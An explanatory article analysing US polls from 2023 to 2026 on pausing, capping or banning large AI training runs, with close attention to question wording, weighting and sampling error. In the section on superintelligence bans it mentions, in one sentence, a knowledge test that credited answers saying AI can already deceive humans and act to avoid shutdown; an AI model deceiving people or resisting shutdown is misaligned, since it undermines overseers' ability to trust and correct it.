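# Public opinion polls on pausing or capping large AI training runs

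## What were people asked about a pause in April 2023, and what did they answer?

Polls on pausing or capping AI training measure public support for halting the largest computations that produce new AI models, or for limiting their size. American pollsters took up the subject in early April 2023, days after an open letter called for a six-month halt, and have returned to it many times since. Most have asked about "AI development" in general. Few have mentioned training or computing power, which the proposals would restrict, so the exact wording of each question matters a great deal.

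### The open letter

The letter, dated 22 March, was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. On 29 March Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by early May there were more than 27,000. They asked every AI laboratory to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They added that their proposal "does not mean a pause on AI development in general".

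A training run is the computation in which developers build an AI model from data, before anyone uses it. They feed the model huge amounts of text or images and gradually adjust its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in operations such as single additions and multiplications. Developers had found that runs with more compute tended to produce more capable models, so proposals to slow AI down often focus on the largest runs.

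A pause halts some AI development or training, for a set time or until a condition is met. A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a stated amount of compute, and it can stay in force for years while smaller runs continue. The letter called for a pause on systems above a certain level of ability. That threshold is hard to enforce because nobody knows how powerful a system is until they have trained it, whereas a developer can calculate the compute beforehand. The signatories came closer to a cap in another passage, where they quoted with approval OpenAI's remark that the most advanced developers might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

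### How an online poll works

All the polls in this section used opt-in panels, which are groups of people who have signed up to answer surveys. These people are not a random sample of the country, so the pollster has to make them resemble one. For its poll of 7–11 April, the polling firm YouGov drew a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of US households, and then picked panel members who matched them. This method is called "sample matching".

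After the interviews, YouGov weighted the responses by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, party, and turnout and vote in the 2020 election. If a group makes up 4% of the population but only 2% of the sample, for example, the pollster counts each of its members twice. In a June 2023 poll that used the same method, YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), the weights ranged from 0.081 to 5.744, so the most heavily weighted respondent's answers counted about 70 times as much as the least heavily weighted respondent's.

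Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster includes. People who join survey panels may think differently about technology from neighbours of the same age, education and party, and weighting on those characteristics will not remove that difference. The margin of error doesn't account for it either, because it covers only how much a result would vary by chance if the pollster repeated the same procedure with new respondents.

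### YouGov's poll of 3 April

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about the pause in a three-question survey on 3 April. It first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. It then told respondents that "More than 1,000 technology leaders recently signed an open letter". It explained that the signatories wanted researchers everywhere to stop work on "certain large-scale AI systems" for half a year or longer, because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then asked whether respondents would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".

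Of those who answered, 69% supported a pause, 41% strongly and 28% somewhat. Another 9% somewhat opposed it, 4% strongly opposed it, and 18% were not sure. With a sample this size, the sampling error on the 69% is less than a percentage point, or perhaps a little more after weighting, so any serious doubt about the figure has to concern the panel or the question.

The letter called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and expressly left the rest of AI development alone. YouGov's question was much broader. Its preamble mentioned "certain large-scale AI systems", but people were asked to support or oppose a pause on "some kinds of AI development", and each respondent could decide which kinds. Someone thinking of faked videos and someone thinking of military drones could both say yes without expressing a view on training a successor to GPT-4. YouGov also didn't mention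 who would impose the pause or what drawbacks it might have. The 69% support is therefore good evidence that many Americans liked the idea of a pause somewhere in AI that week, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the pause the letter proposed, and no evidence of their views on a compute cap.

### Three wordings

YouGov's question could also be criticized as one-sided, because it told people about a thousand technology leaders who wanted a pause and mentioned nobody who opposed one. YouGov tested whether this mattered in its poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It used a split-ballot test, in which random groups of respondents see different wordings of the same question. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too big to be due to chance must come from the wording.

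One group saw a plain wording, which asked about "some kinds of AI development" with no preamble. Another saw the original wording of 3 April. The last group saw a balanced wording, in which YouGov added to the original that critics thought the letter "overstated risks" and threatened research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society".

Support was 57% with the plain wording, 61% with the original and 60% with the balanced one. Opposition was 22%, 19% and 20% respectively. YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here, at least for the wording tested". AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a research group's running list, gives 58% support and 23% opposition for the plain wording, each one point higher than in YouGov's article, probably because of rounding.

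That conclusion is a bit stronger than the test allows. A thousand people across three wordings is about 333 in each group. When support stands near 59%, the standard error of the gap between two groups, meaning the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, is

√(0.59 × 0.41 × (1/333 + 1/333)) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

By convention, a gap counts as more than chance if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which is about 7.5 points here. Weighting raises this threshold, because a sample in which some people count for far more than others carries less information than its size suggests. If the April weights were as uneven as the ones YouGov published in June, the threshold would be nearly 9 points.

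The gap between the plain and the original wording was 4 points, which is consistent with the preamble having no effect and also with it having added 11 points of support. If the true effect was 5 points, a plausible size for a one-sided preamble, a test this small had roughly a one in four chance of detecting it. YouGov did establish that none of the wordings it tested turned majority support into minority support. Opposition would have had to more than double to match support, and it came nowhere close to that when people read the critics' case.

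### From 69% to 61% on the same words

Support for a pause fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% a week later, even though both polls used the same preamble and question. Opposition rose from 13% to 19%. The drop in support is about three standard errors, or two and a half after allowing for uneven survey weights, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

Timing is one possible explanation for the drop. YouGov ran the earlier poll when the letter was fresh in the news, and by the second week of April its critics had had longer to reply. But YouGov asked 2,000 adult citizens the plain wording again on 1–5 June and found 56% in support, 20% opposed and 23% not sure, almost exactly the April result. If fading news coverage caused the drop, it did so within about a week and had little further effect by June.

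The population also changed, from US adults to US adult citizens, but this cannot have had much effect. Even if one in ten adults were not citizens, which is a high estimate, and all of them favoured a pause, including them would raise support only from 61% to 65%.

Question order is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the drop in support. On 3 April, the pause question came right after one about AI outsmarting humans. In the later poll, YouGov first asked how likely humanity was to die out, then asked about nine possible causes. These questions could have raised support for a pause by drawing attention to extinction, or lowered it by making AI seem a middling danger, since more people worried about nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. The respondents may also have differed, because people who answer a three-question survey on the day it appears may not resemble those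 who complete a longer one over five days. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so the data cannot separate their effects. Still, the drop shows that circumstances outside the question can move support by 8 points, more than any change of wording did in the split-ballot test.

### The Rethink Priorities poll

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked a similar question in the same month. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) aimed to repeat and extend YouGov's work. They recruited respondents on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and paid them £0.75 for about five minutes. Respondents saw only the title "A survey about current attitudes" before they entered, so an interest in AI could not draw them in. Of the 2,523 people who started, 2,444 finished and passed the attention checks.

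The fieldwork almost certainly took place on 14 April. The full report gives that date throughout, including in its formal disclosure of methods, and AI Impacts gives the same date. The version that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 14 April in the summary but 21 April in the method section.

Elsey and Moss kept most of YouGov's question but changed the preamble. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had written "More than 1,000", and added a short statement of the opposing view, attributed to "other technology leaders". They also offered a neutral answer, which YouGov had not.

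Prolific's users are not a cross-section of the country, and Elsey and Moss did not use quotas to make them one. They relied on multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP, which works in two steps. The regression step estimates how the answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and with how Republican the state voted in 2020. Where the sample holds only a handful of people of some type, the model leans on what similar people answered. For poststratification the analysts divide the whole adult population into cells, one for each combination of characteristics, such as women over 65 with a degree, a middling income and a Republican affiliation in Ohio. They take the model's predicted level of support in each cell, multiply it by the number of people who live in that cell according to census data, add up the results and divide by the total population:

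estimated support = Σ (people in cell × predicted support in cell) ÷ Σ (people in cell).

The method can correct for an unrepresentative sample as long as the Prolific users in a cell have similar views to the other people in it. The most obvious reason they might not is that people who take surveys for money spend a lot of time online. Elsey and Moss checked this by re-weighting the sample by how often respondents used the internet, and got nearly the same results. Infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI, so a sample with too many heavy internet users would, if anything, understate public concern.

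Their estimate was 51% in support of a pause, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who did not know.

| Poll (2023) | Context before the question | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, original wording | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
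| YouGov, 7–11 April, balanced wording | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, plain wording | None | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders for, "other" leaders against | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| YouGov, 1–5 June, plain wording | None | 56% | 20% | 23% | 74% |

The last column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure, which makes polls with different answer options more comparable. The results still differ, with supporters outnumbering opponents by more than five to one on 3 April and by two to one in the Rethink Priorities poll.

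Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may explain the lower support. That may be so, but YouGov's balanced wording also included the critics' view, and support there was 60%. A subtler difference may have mattered more. YouGov's balanced wording set a thousand technology leaders against unnamed "critics". Elsey and Moss described technology leaders on both sides without saying how many, so respondents who wanted to go along with the experts had no majority to follow.

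People without much of a view tend to choose a neutral answer when there is one, and otherwise say they are unsure or lean mildly one way. In Elsey and Moss's survey, the neutral answer seems mostly to have replaced "not sure", since 24% were neutral or unsure, against 20% or 21% unsure in YouGov's April test. If Elsey and Moss had removed the neutral option, and the fifth who chose it had divided in the same proportions as everyone else, support would have been about 64%, higher than in any arm of YouGov's test. The gap between their 51% support and YouGov's 60% is therefore partly due to the different answer options. But the neutral option can't explain why Elsey and Moss found more opposition than YouGov did, because it can only draw people away from opposition. Something else, such as the preamble or the Prolific sample, must have raised that figure.

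### Who supported a pause

Elsey and Moss found more support than opposition in every group they examined. Women were more favourable than men, and men were about one and a half times as likely to be opposed. The oldest respondents were the most supportive. YouGov found the same pattern in June, when it asked the question in its plain wording. Among women, 59% were in support and 14% were opposed, compared with 53% and 27% of men. Support was 47% among adults under 30 and 61% among those aged 65 and over, with opposition at 29% and 11%.

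Younger adults were less keen on a pause than older ones, even though they were more worried about extinction. In its poll of 7–11 April, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Yet when Elsey and Moss held age and other characteristics constant, people who thought extinction more likely were also more likely to favour a pause. Both findings can be true if older people had other reasons for wanting AI to slow down, or simply liked new technology less. In YouGov's April test, people who often use AI tools were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, but they were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure.

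Support for a pause did not clearly differ by party in the Rethink Priorities poll. This slightly surprised Elsey and Moss, because Democrats in the same sample were keener than Republicans on having a federal agency regulate AI. They suggest that respondents may have pictured laboratories choosing to pause without government involvement. By June, YouGov found more support among Republicans (63%) than Democrats (53%), a gap too large to be due to chance. Neither pollster specified who would do the pausing, so a Republican who hoped companies would stop voluntarily would have given the same answer as a Democrat who wanted Congress to make them.

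## Does the public want AI slowed, paused, capped or banned?

Since April 2023 pollsters have asked about both milder and tougher measures than a six-month pause. Their mildest questions are only about whether AI is moving too fast. Others are about a pause enforced by law, restrictions on training, or a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Support depends at least as much on the alternatives people can choose from as on how tough the measure is.

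### Is AI moving too fast?

In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates government action against extreme risks from AI, released the first of its many polls. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for the institute on 18–21 July. According to AI Impacts' list of surveys, 72% chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and 12% chose "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence". Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives the share for speeding up as 8%, but AI Impacts lists that figure under another question in the same poll, where 82% preferred to "go slowly and deliberately" after reading brief arguments.

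Neither question, as AI Impacts lists them, offered the option of keeping the current pace. The polling firm Public First had included that option in an online survey of 2,052 people in March 2023, a few days before the open letter. In that survey, 39% wanted AI development to continue at around the same pace, 33% wanted it slower and 11% wanted it faster. Among people who wanted a change of pace, 75% in Public First's survey and 86% in the AI Policy Institute's wanted a slower one. Much of the gap between Public First's 33% and the institute's 72% therefore seems to come from whether people could choose the current pace. The rest may be due to the four months of AI news between the surveys, or to the institute polling only voters.

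A Fox News poll in December 2025 also gave voters two options, each with a reason. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

In 2026 several pollsters asked whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. It used a probability-based panel, which means that the research organisation NORC recruits members at random from the whole population and people cannot sign themselves up. In the poll, 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay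 and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Other results from the year range from a half to almost three quarters:

- In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people from online panels how they felt about "the current pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing", and 57% said it was moving too fast.
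- In May, an Economist/YouGov poll put the figure at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- In September, half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, as Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed.

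The table shows the polls that offered a middle option and published the full breakdown of answers. Its last column leaves out everyone who was unsure or gave no answer.

| Poll | Slow down, or too fast | Same pace, or about right | Speed up, or too slow | Slow down or too fast, among those who chose a pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% | 40% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 60% |
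| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 67% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share of people saying "too fast", but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Among people who chose a pace, the share saying "too fast" was 10 points higher in Pew's survey. A likely explanation is that many people who would have told Pew they were unsure told AP-NORC that the pace was about right. Americans probably did not become more relaxed between February and September, because YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes the opposite.

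People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to stop it. A teacher worried about chatbots in class and a researcher worried about losing control of AI might both say "too fast" but not agree on any policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The party split looks different from June 2023, when YouGov found more support for a six-month pause among Republicans than among Democrats. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. YouGov found a similar gap in September 2026, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump had spoken against slowing AI, which may have moved some Republicans, but no pollster has isolated that effect.

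### A pause enforced by law

The AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll also asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", which 49% supported and 25% opposed. Six weeks earlier, YouGov had found that 56% supported and 20% opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The 7-point difference in support is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The mention of legal enforcement may have lowered support, but the institute's question also had no six-month limit and asked about research rather than development, so the cause is uncertain.

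The AI Policy Institute reported that Republicans backed the legally enforced pause by two to one, about the same ratio as voters overall. This also makes it less likely that Republicans had favoured a pause only because they assumed it would be voluntary for companies.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, commissioned the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development until it is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must therefore have supported both. A person could consistently want a pause first and slow development afterwards. But respondents rated each approach separately, so the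 results do not show which one they would pick.

The AI Policy Institute made voters pick in June 2026, in an opt-in panel survey of 1,007 likely voters. One option would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls this a ban, but it is really a pause, since it would end once a condition is met. It did well or badly depending on what it was up against:

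| Choice offered | Chose the pause | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Pause or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The institute concludes that the 63% were mostly rejecting a lack of regulation. That fits the numbers, and it seriously weakens the claim that support for a pause proves the public prefers it to other policies. Most voters who want something done about AI seem content with rules that let development continue.

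However, the standards option was very attractive. It would require companies to build in guardrails that stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. A voter who feared losing control of AI would get what they wanted from this option if the guardrails worked. Many people who favour a pause doubt that anyone yet knows how to build such guardrails. The survey did not ask what voters would want if companies could not meet the standards.

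A separate question in the survey asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 82% agreed while 8% disagreed. Democrats and Republicans were one point apart. This too would halt some AI development until a condition is met, yet it had almost four times the support that the pause got when respondents chose between a pause and standards. Here respondents did not have to choose between the proposal and an alternative, and people answering agree-or-disagree questions tend to agree. Sentience Institute saw signs of that tendency in 2023, when 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% said they opposed it when the question was about opposing such regulation. These figures add up to 108%, but they could not have exceeded 100% if people had answered both versions consistently.

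### Limits on training and compute

Few pollsters have asked about training. In September 2023 YouGov questioned 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 67% thought the power of AI models should be restricted, according to the institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. The institute's *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* reports a December survey of 1,222 voters, in which 75% said the government should restrict what private companies can do "when training AI models" and 64% supported giving the government the ability to shut down the riskiest AI research in an emergency.

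The 75% is the highest figure for any restriction on training, but it is weak evidence of support for a compute cap. The most familiar argument about training in 2023 concerned data, including whether companies could use people's writing and pictures without permission. Ipsos found in April 2023 that 66% supported "regulating what data AI can use to train itself", with 18% opposed. In Public First's March survey, 32% wanted companies to train only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. Many people who wanted limits on data could have told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted restrictions on training without caring about the size of training runs.

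Other questions concerned the hardware used for training. In July 2023, after reading brief arguments, 56% of respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll supported regulating the supply chain of specialised chips and 18% opposed it. In September, 73% wanted to restrict Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from American firms. Neither policy would necessarily limit the size of an American company's training runs, and the September question was partly about China as a rival.

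The closest any poll came to asking about a compute cap was Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which tracks American attitudes to AI and to the possibility that AI could have feelings. In 2023, 64% supported a global ban on data centres "large enough to train AI systems that are smarter than humans". This would limit the size of data centres, but the survey gave respondents no specific size. Support for banning smarter-than-human AI itself was almost the same, at 63%, so people may have been responding mainly to the idea of AI outsmarting humans rather than to the method of preventing it.

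Recent opposition to data centres doesn't show whether people want to limit training compute. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them without AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to allowing them with guardrails. People also have reasons unrelated to training to oppose a nearby data centre, such as electricity bills, and a company that cannot build in one town can build in another.

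None of these questions gave a numerical limit, such as 10²⁶ operations per training run. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) collected that year's questions on slowing and pausing AI, and none of them mentioned compute. If any pollster has since asked about a numerical cap, the result has attracted little notice. Such a question would be hard to word well, because almost nobody knows how much computing 10²⁶ operations is. A pollster could instead ask about training runs larger than any so far, which people could understand without the number.

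### Bans on superintelligence

Support for bans depends on what would be banned. In March 2023, 24% of Public First's respondents called "banning new research into AI" a good idea, and 48% called it a bad one. The 63% support that Sentience Institute found later that year was for banning a particular kind of AI that did not exist and that many people found frightening.

Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey first read about superhuman AI, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). They read that it would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that many researchers thought it could follow within months or weeks of AI that matched human experts. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated lists of possible benefits and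 dangers.

In a poll reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% wanted it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Advocates can combine these groups to say that 64% oppose building superhuman AI under current conditions. But only the first group wanted a permanent ban, and people in the second might disagree widely about how much proof of safety they needed.

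The reading material could have affected these answers, since few people think about superhuman AI in such detail before being polled. But it covered both sides, and without it respondents might have barely understood the question. Among respondents with high scores on a test of AI knowledge, 72% wanted superhuman AI either never or only once it was safe, compared with 49% of those with low scores. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because respondents got credit for saying that AI can already deceive humans and take actions to avoid being shut down. People who had followed news about AI's dangers would therefore tend to score higher.

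A year later, at the end of September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it. The same firm ran both surveys, but the 58% does not show that opposition fell from 64% or rose from 30%, because someone who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe could reasonably answer either way. If all of the "never" group and most of the "only when safe" group opposed it, the result would be about 58% without anyone having changed their mind.

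### Has support grown?

The difference between 49% support for a pause in July 2023 and 64% in autumn 2025 is not good evidence that support rose. The earlier question specified legal enforcement, while the later one was about a pause lasting until AI was proven safe and followed several descriptions of advanced AI. The samples also differed. A change of wording or context can easily produce a 15-point gap, and in June 2026 changing only the alternative to a pause moved support for a pause by 42 points.

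The questions about pace are more alike, and they suggest that concern has probably grown, though the size of the increase depends on the pollster. In 2023, 49% of Sentience Institute's respondents thought AI development was too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's 2026 poll. Among only those who chose a pace, the increase is smaller, from 60% to 65%, but it is from 60% to 75% if Pew's 2026 survey is used instead of AP-NORC's.

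People also seem more surprised by AI's progress. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, compared with 42% in Public First's survey three years earlier. People who are surprised by this progress may still welcome it.

The best evidence of change comes from repeating a question in the same words. YouGov repeated its plain question on a six-month pause, and support barely changed between April and June 2023. AI Impacts lists another YouGov result from that year as 58% strongly in support, 22% somewhat in support and 19% opposed. The 58% was probably total support, including the 22% somewhat in support, in which case opinion had hardly moved since the spring. If the figures were correct as listed, support would have jumped to 80% and almost nobody would have been unsure.

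The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, has repeated some AI questions more recently with a probability-based panel. It interviewed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and most of them took part both times. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far too much to be chance. Annenberg did not ask about pausing AI or limiting training, and no pollster appears to have repeated a question on either in the same words since 2023.

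## How firm are these opinions?

People can tell a pollster they support a pause on AI without ever having thought about one. Rethink Priorities raised this doubt about its own April 2023 poll, in which 51% supported a pause. Its researchers called the topic "likely novel to most respondents" and wanted to be sure their questions drew out "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

A pseudo-opinion is an answer made up on the spot. Survey researchers have found that some people will give a view even on a law that does not exist, because they want to be helpful or don't want to look ignorant. They base their answers on what the question suggests and on their general outlook rather than choosing at random, so someone who distrusts technology companies may back a pause without knowing what it would stop. If many answers are pseudo-opinions, they should change easily when a pollster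 mentions a drawback, an argument or another option. Individuals should also contradict themselves when asked again later, although the totals could stay the same if equal numbers switched each way.

### How well people think they understand AI

In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens how well they understood "the issues surrounding artificial intelligence". 14% said a great deal and 41% a fair amount, while 40% said not very much or not at all. In April 2023, only 21% were unsure when YouGov asked its plain question about a six-month pause. Unless people felt better informed in 2023 than in 2025, at least 19% must have taken a side on a pause while feeling they understood the issues little or not at all.

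Those people would distort the result only if they leaned towards a pause more than everyone else did, and there is some sign that they do. In the 2025 poll, 44% of women and 68% of men said they understood the issues at least a fair amount, as did 44% of people aged 65 and over and 73% of adults under 30. Women and older people were also the most supportive of a pause in 2023.

But people's ratings of their own understanding partly measure confidence. On the Future of Life Institute's imperfect test of AI knowledge, high scorers were more cautious about superhuman AI than low scorers. Ignorance probably explains some of the support for a pause, but nobody has shown that it explains most.

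### Salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when no pollster has raised it. In the April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. When it repeated the question in June, 68% worried little or not at all. When respondents to the April poll had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In the same poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected the reverse.

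These findings are consistent with support for a pause, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want time to reduce the harm. A pause also appeals to people who don't fear extinction. According to AI Impacts, the risks most on people's minds in 2023 were misinformation and deepfakes, lost jobs, and surveillance. Rethink Priorities also had no figures on how much people worry about other issues, and many people who fear nuclear war probably go weeks without thinking about it.

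Answers about whether AI would do more good or harm varied between polls. Shortly before the Rethink Priorities poll, Monmouth University found that only 9% expected more good than harm and 41% expected more harm. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description of AI, as computers that "can think for themselves", may have frightened people. Estimates of extinction risk varied too, with AI Impacts finding a median of 1% in one survey and 15% in another. If people's beliefs about AI's effects depend this much on the question, their views on a policy meant to prevent those effects are unlikely to be much more stable.

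Public opinion of AI has become more negative since then. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, and 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

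AI ranks near the bottom when voters have to choose between issues. In May, 1% of the 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts polled for Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) picked AI as the top priority for Congress. In July, the news outlet Puck (2026) found that 2% of voters thought AI was the most important issue facing the country and 4% put it first or second, compared with 29% and 45% for the cost of living.

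More people choose AI when they can name as many issues as they like. Before the November midterms, 35% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That was far behind the economy (85%) and health care (69%). So AI matters somewhat to perhaps a third of Americans when they vote, but almost nobody puts it first.

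People can hold firm opinions on issues they rank low. In Puck's poll, just 1% chose abortion as the top issue and 1% chose gun rights, yet many Americans hold very firm views on both. Americans have heard the arguments about abortion and guns for decades, but most have not heard a long public argument about pausing AI. Low salience therefore makes pseudo-opinions more likely, but it does not prove that people have them.

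### Costs

Most poll questions about a pause leave out its possible downsides. People who support a pause in these polls might support it less if they thought it would let China take the lead, slow economic growth or delay a cancer drug by years.

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed. AI Impacts lists an Ipsos question of this kind from 2023. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes another, which Gallup asked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. The December 2025 Fox News poll included a third.

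| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Cautious | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2023 | "Unchecked development of AI" is the bigger risk | Regulation that slows AI development is the bigger risk | 75% | 21% |
| Gallup | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |

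Quinnipiac found something similar in September 2026, when 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, as EconoTimes reported.

These majorities are large, but respondents had to give up little to choose caution. The only downside in the Gallup and Quinnipiac questions was slower AI development, which is not a downside to anyone who thinks AI is developing too fast. The Fox News question mentioned China, but only as a reason for speed, and did not say that being careful might mean falling behind. Voters could assume that the country could be careful and stay ahead.

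Many people want both safety rules and a US lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and at least 59% must have wanted safety rules as well. Gallup did not ask which they would give up if they had to choose. Mentioning foreign rivals can also push people towards caution. In an AI Policy Institute poll covered in Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" that prevented the release of tools terrorists or foreign adversaries could exploit, over moving quickly to build the most powerful AI.

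In September 2026 AP-NORC asked adults how important various aims should be for the government in dealing with AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave high importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Republicans placed more importance than Democrats on economic growth and competing with China.

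AP-NORC let people rate each of those aims as highly as they liked, so someone could call both control and growth "very important" without showing which they would give up. The poll therefore doesn't establish that most people would accept some loss of competitiveness to keep control of AI, though the order of the aims suggests it.

Asking about medicine would be a harder test of support for slowing AI, because people expect the most from AI there. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. But 57% expected good effects on medical research, the only area where the public was optimistic, according to the Miami Herald. No pollster appears to have asked whether people would accept later medical advances in return for slower AI, or to have included a figure for lost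 economic growth in a question.

### Arguments and information

Pollsters can test how firm an opinion is with a message test, which shows respondents opposing arguments and asks which they agree with. In a 2023 test by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, 56% agreed with the argument for slowing AI and 35% with the argument against, according to AI Impacts.

That 35% is higher than the opposition in any of 2023's main polls on a pause, which ranged from 13% to 25%. Support was about the same as for YouGov's plain wording. People who would otherwise have been unsure may have found the case against slowing more persuasive, while most supporters kept their view. But the polls asked different people different questions, and the outcome of a message test depends on how well the pollster writes each message. The result still suggests that a majority can favor slowing AI even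 after hearing a direct counter-argument, though with a narrower lead than in most polls on a pause.

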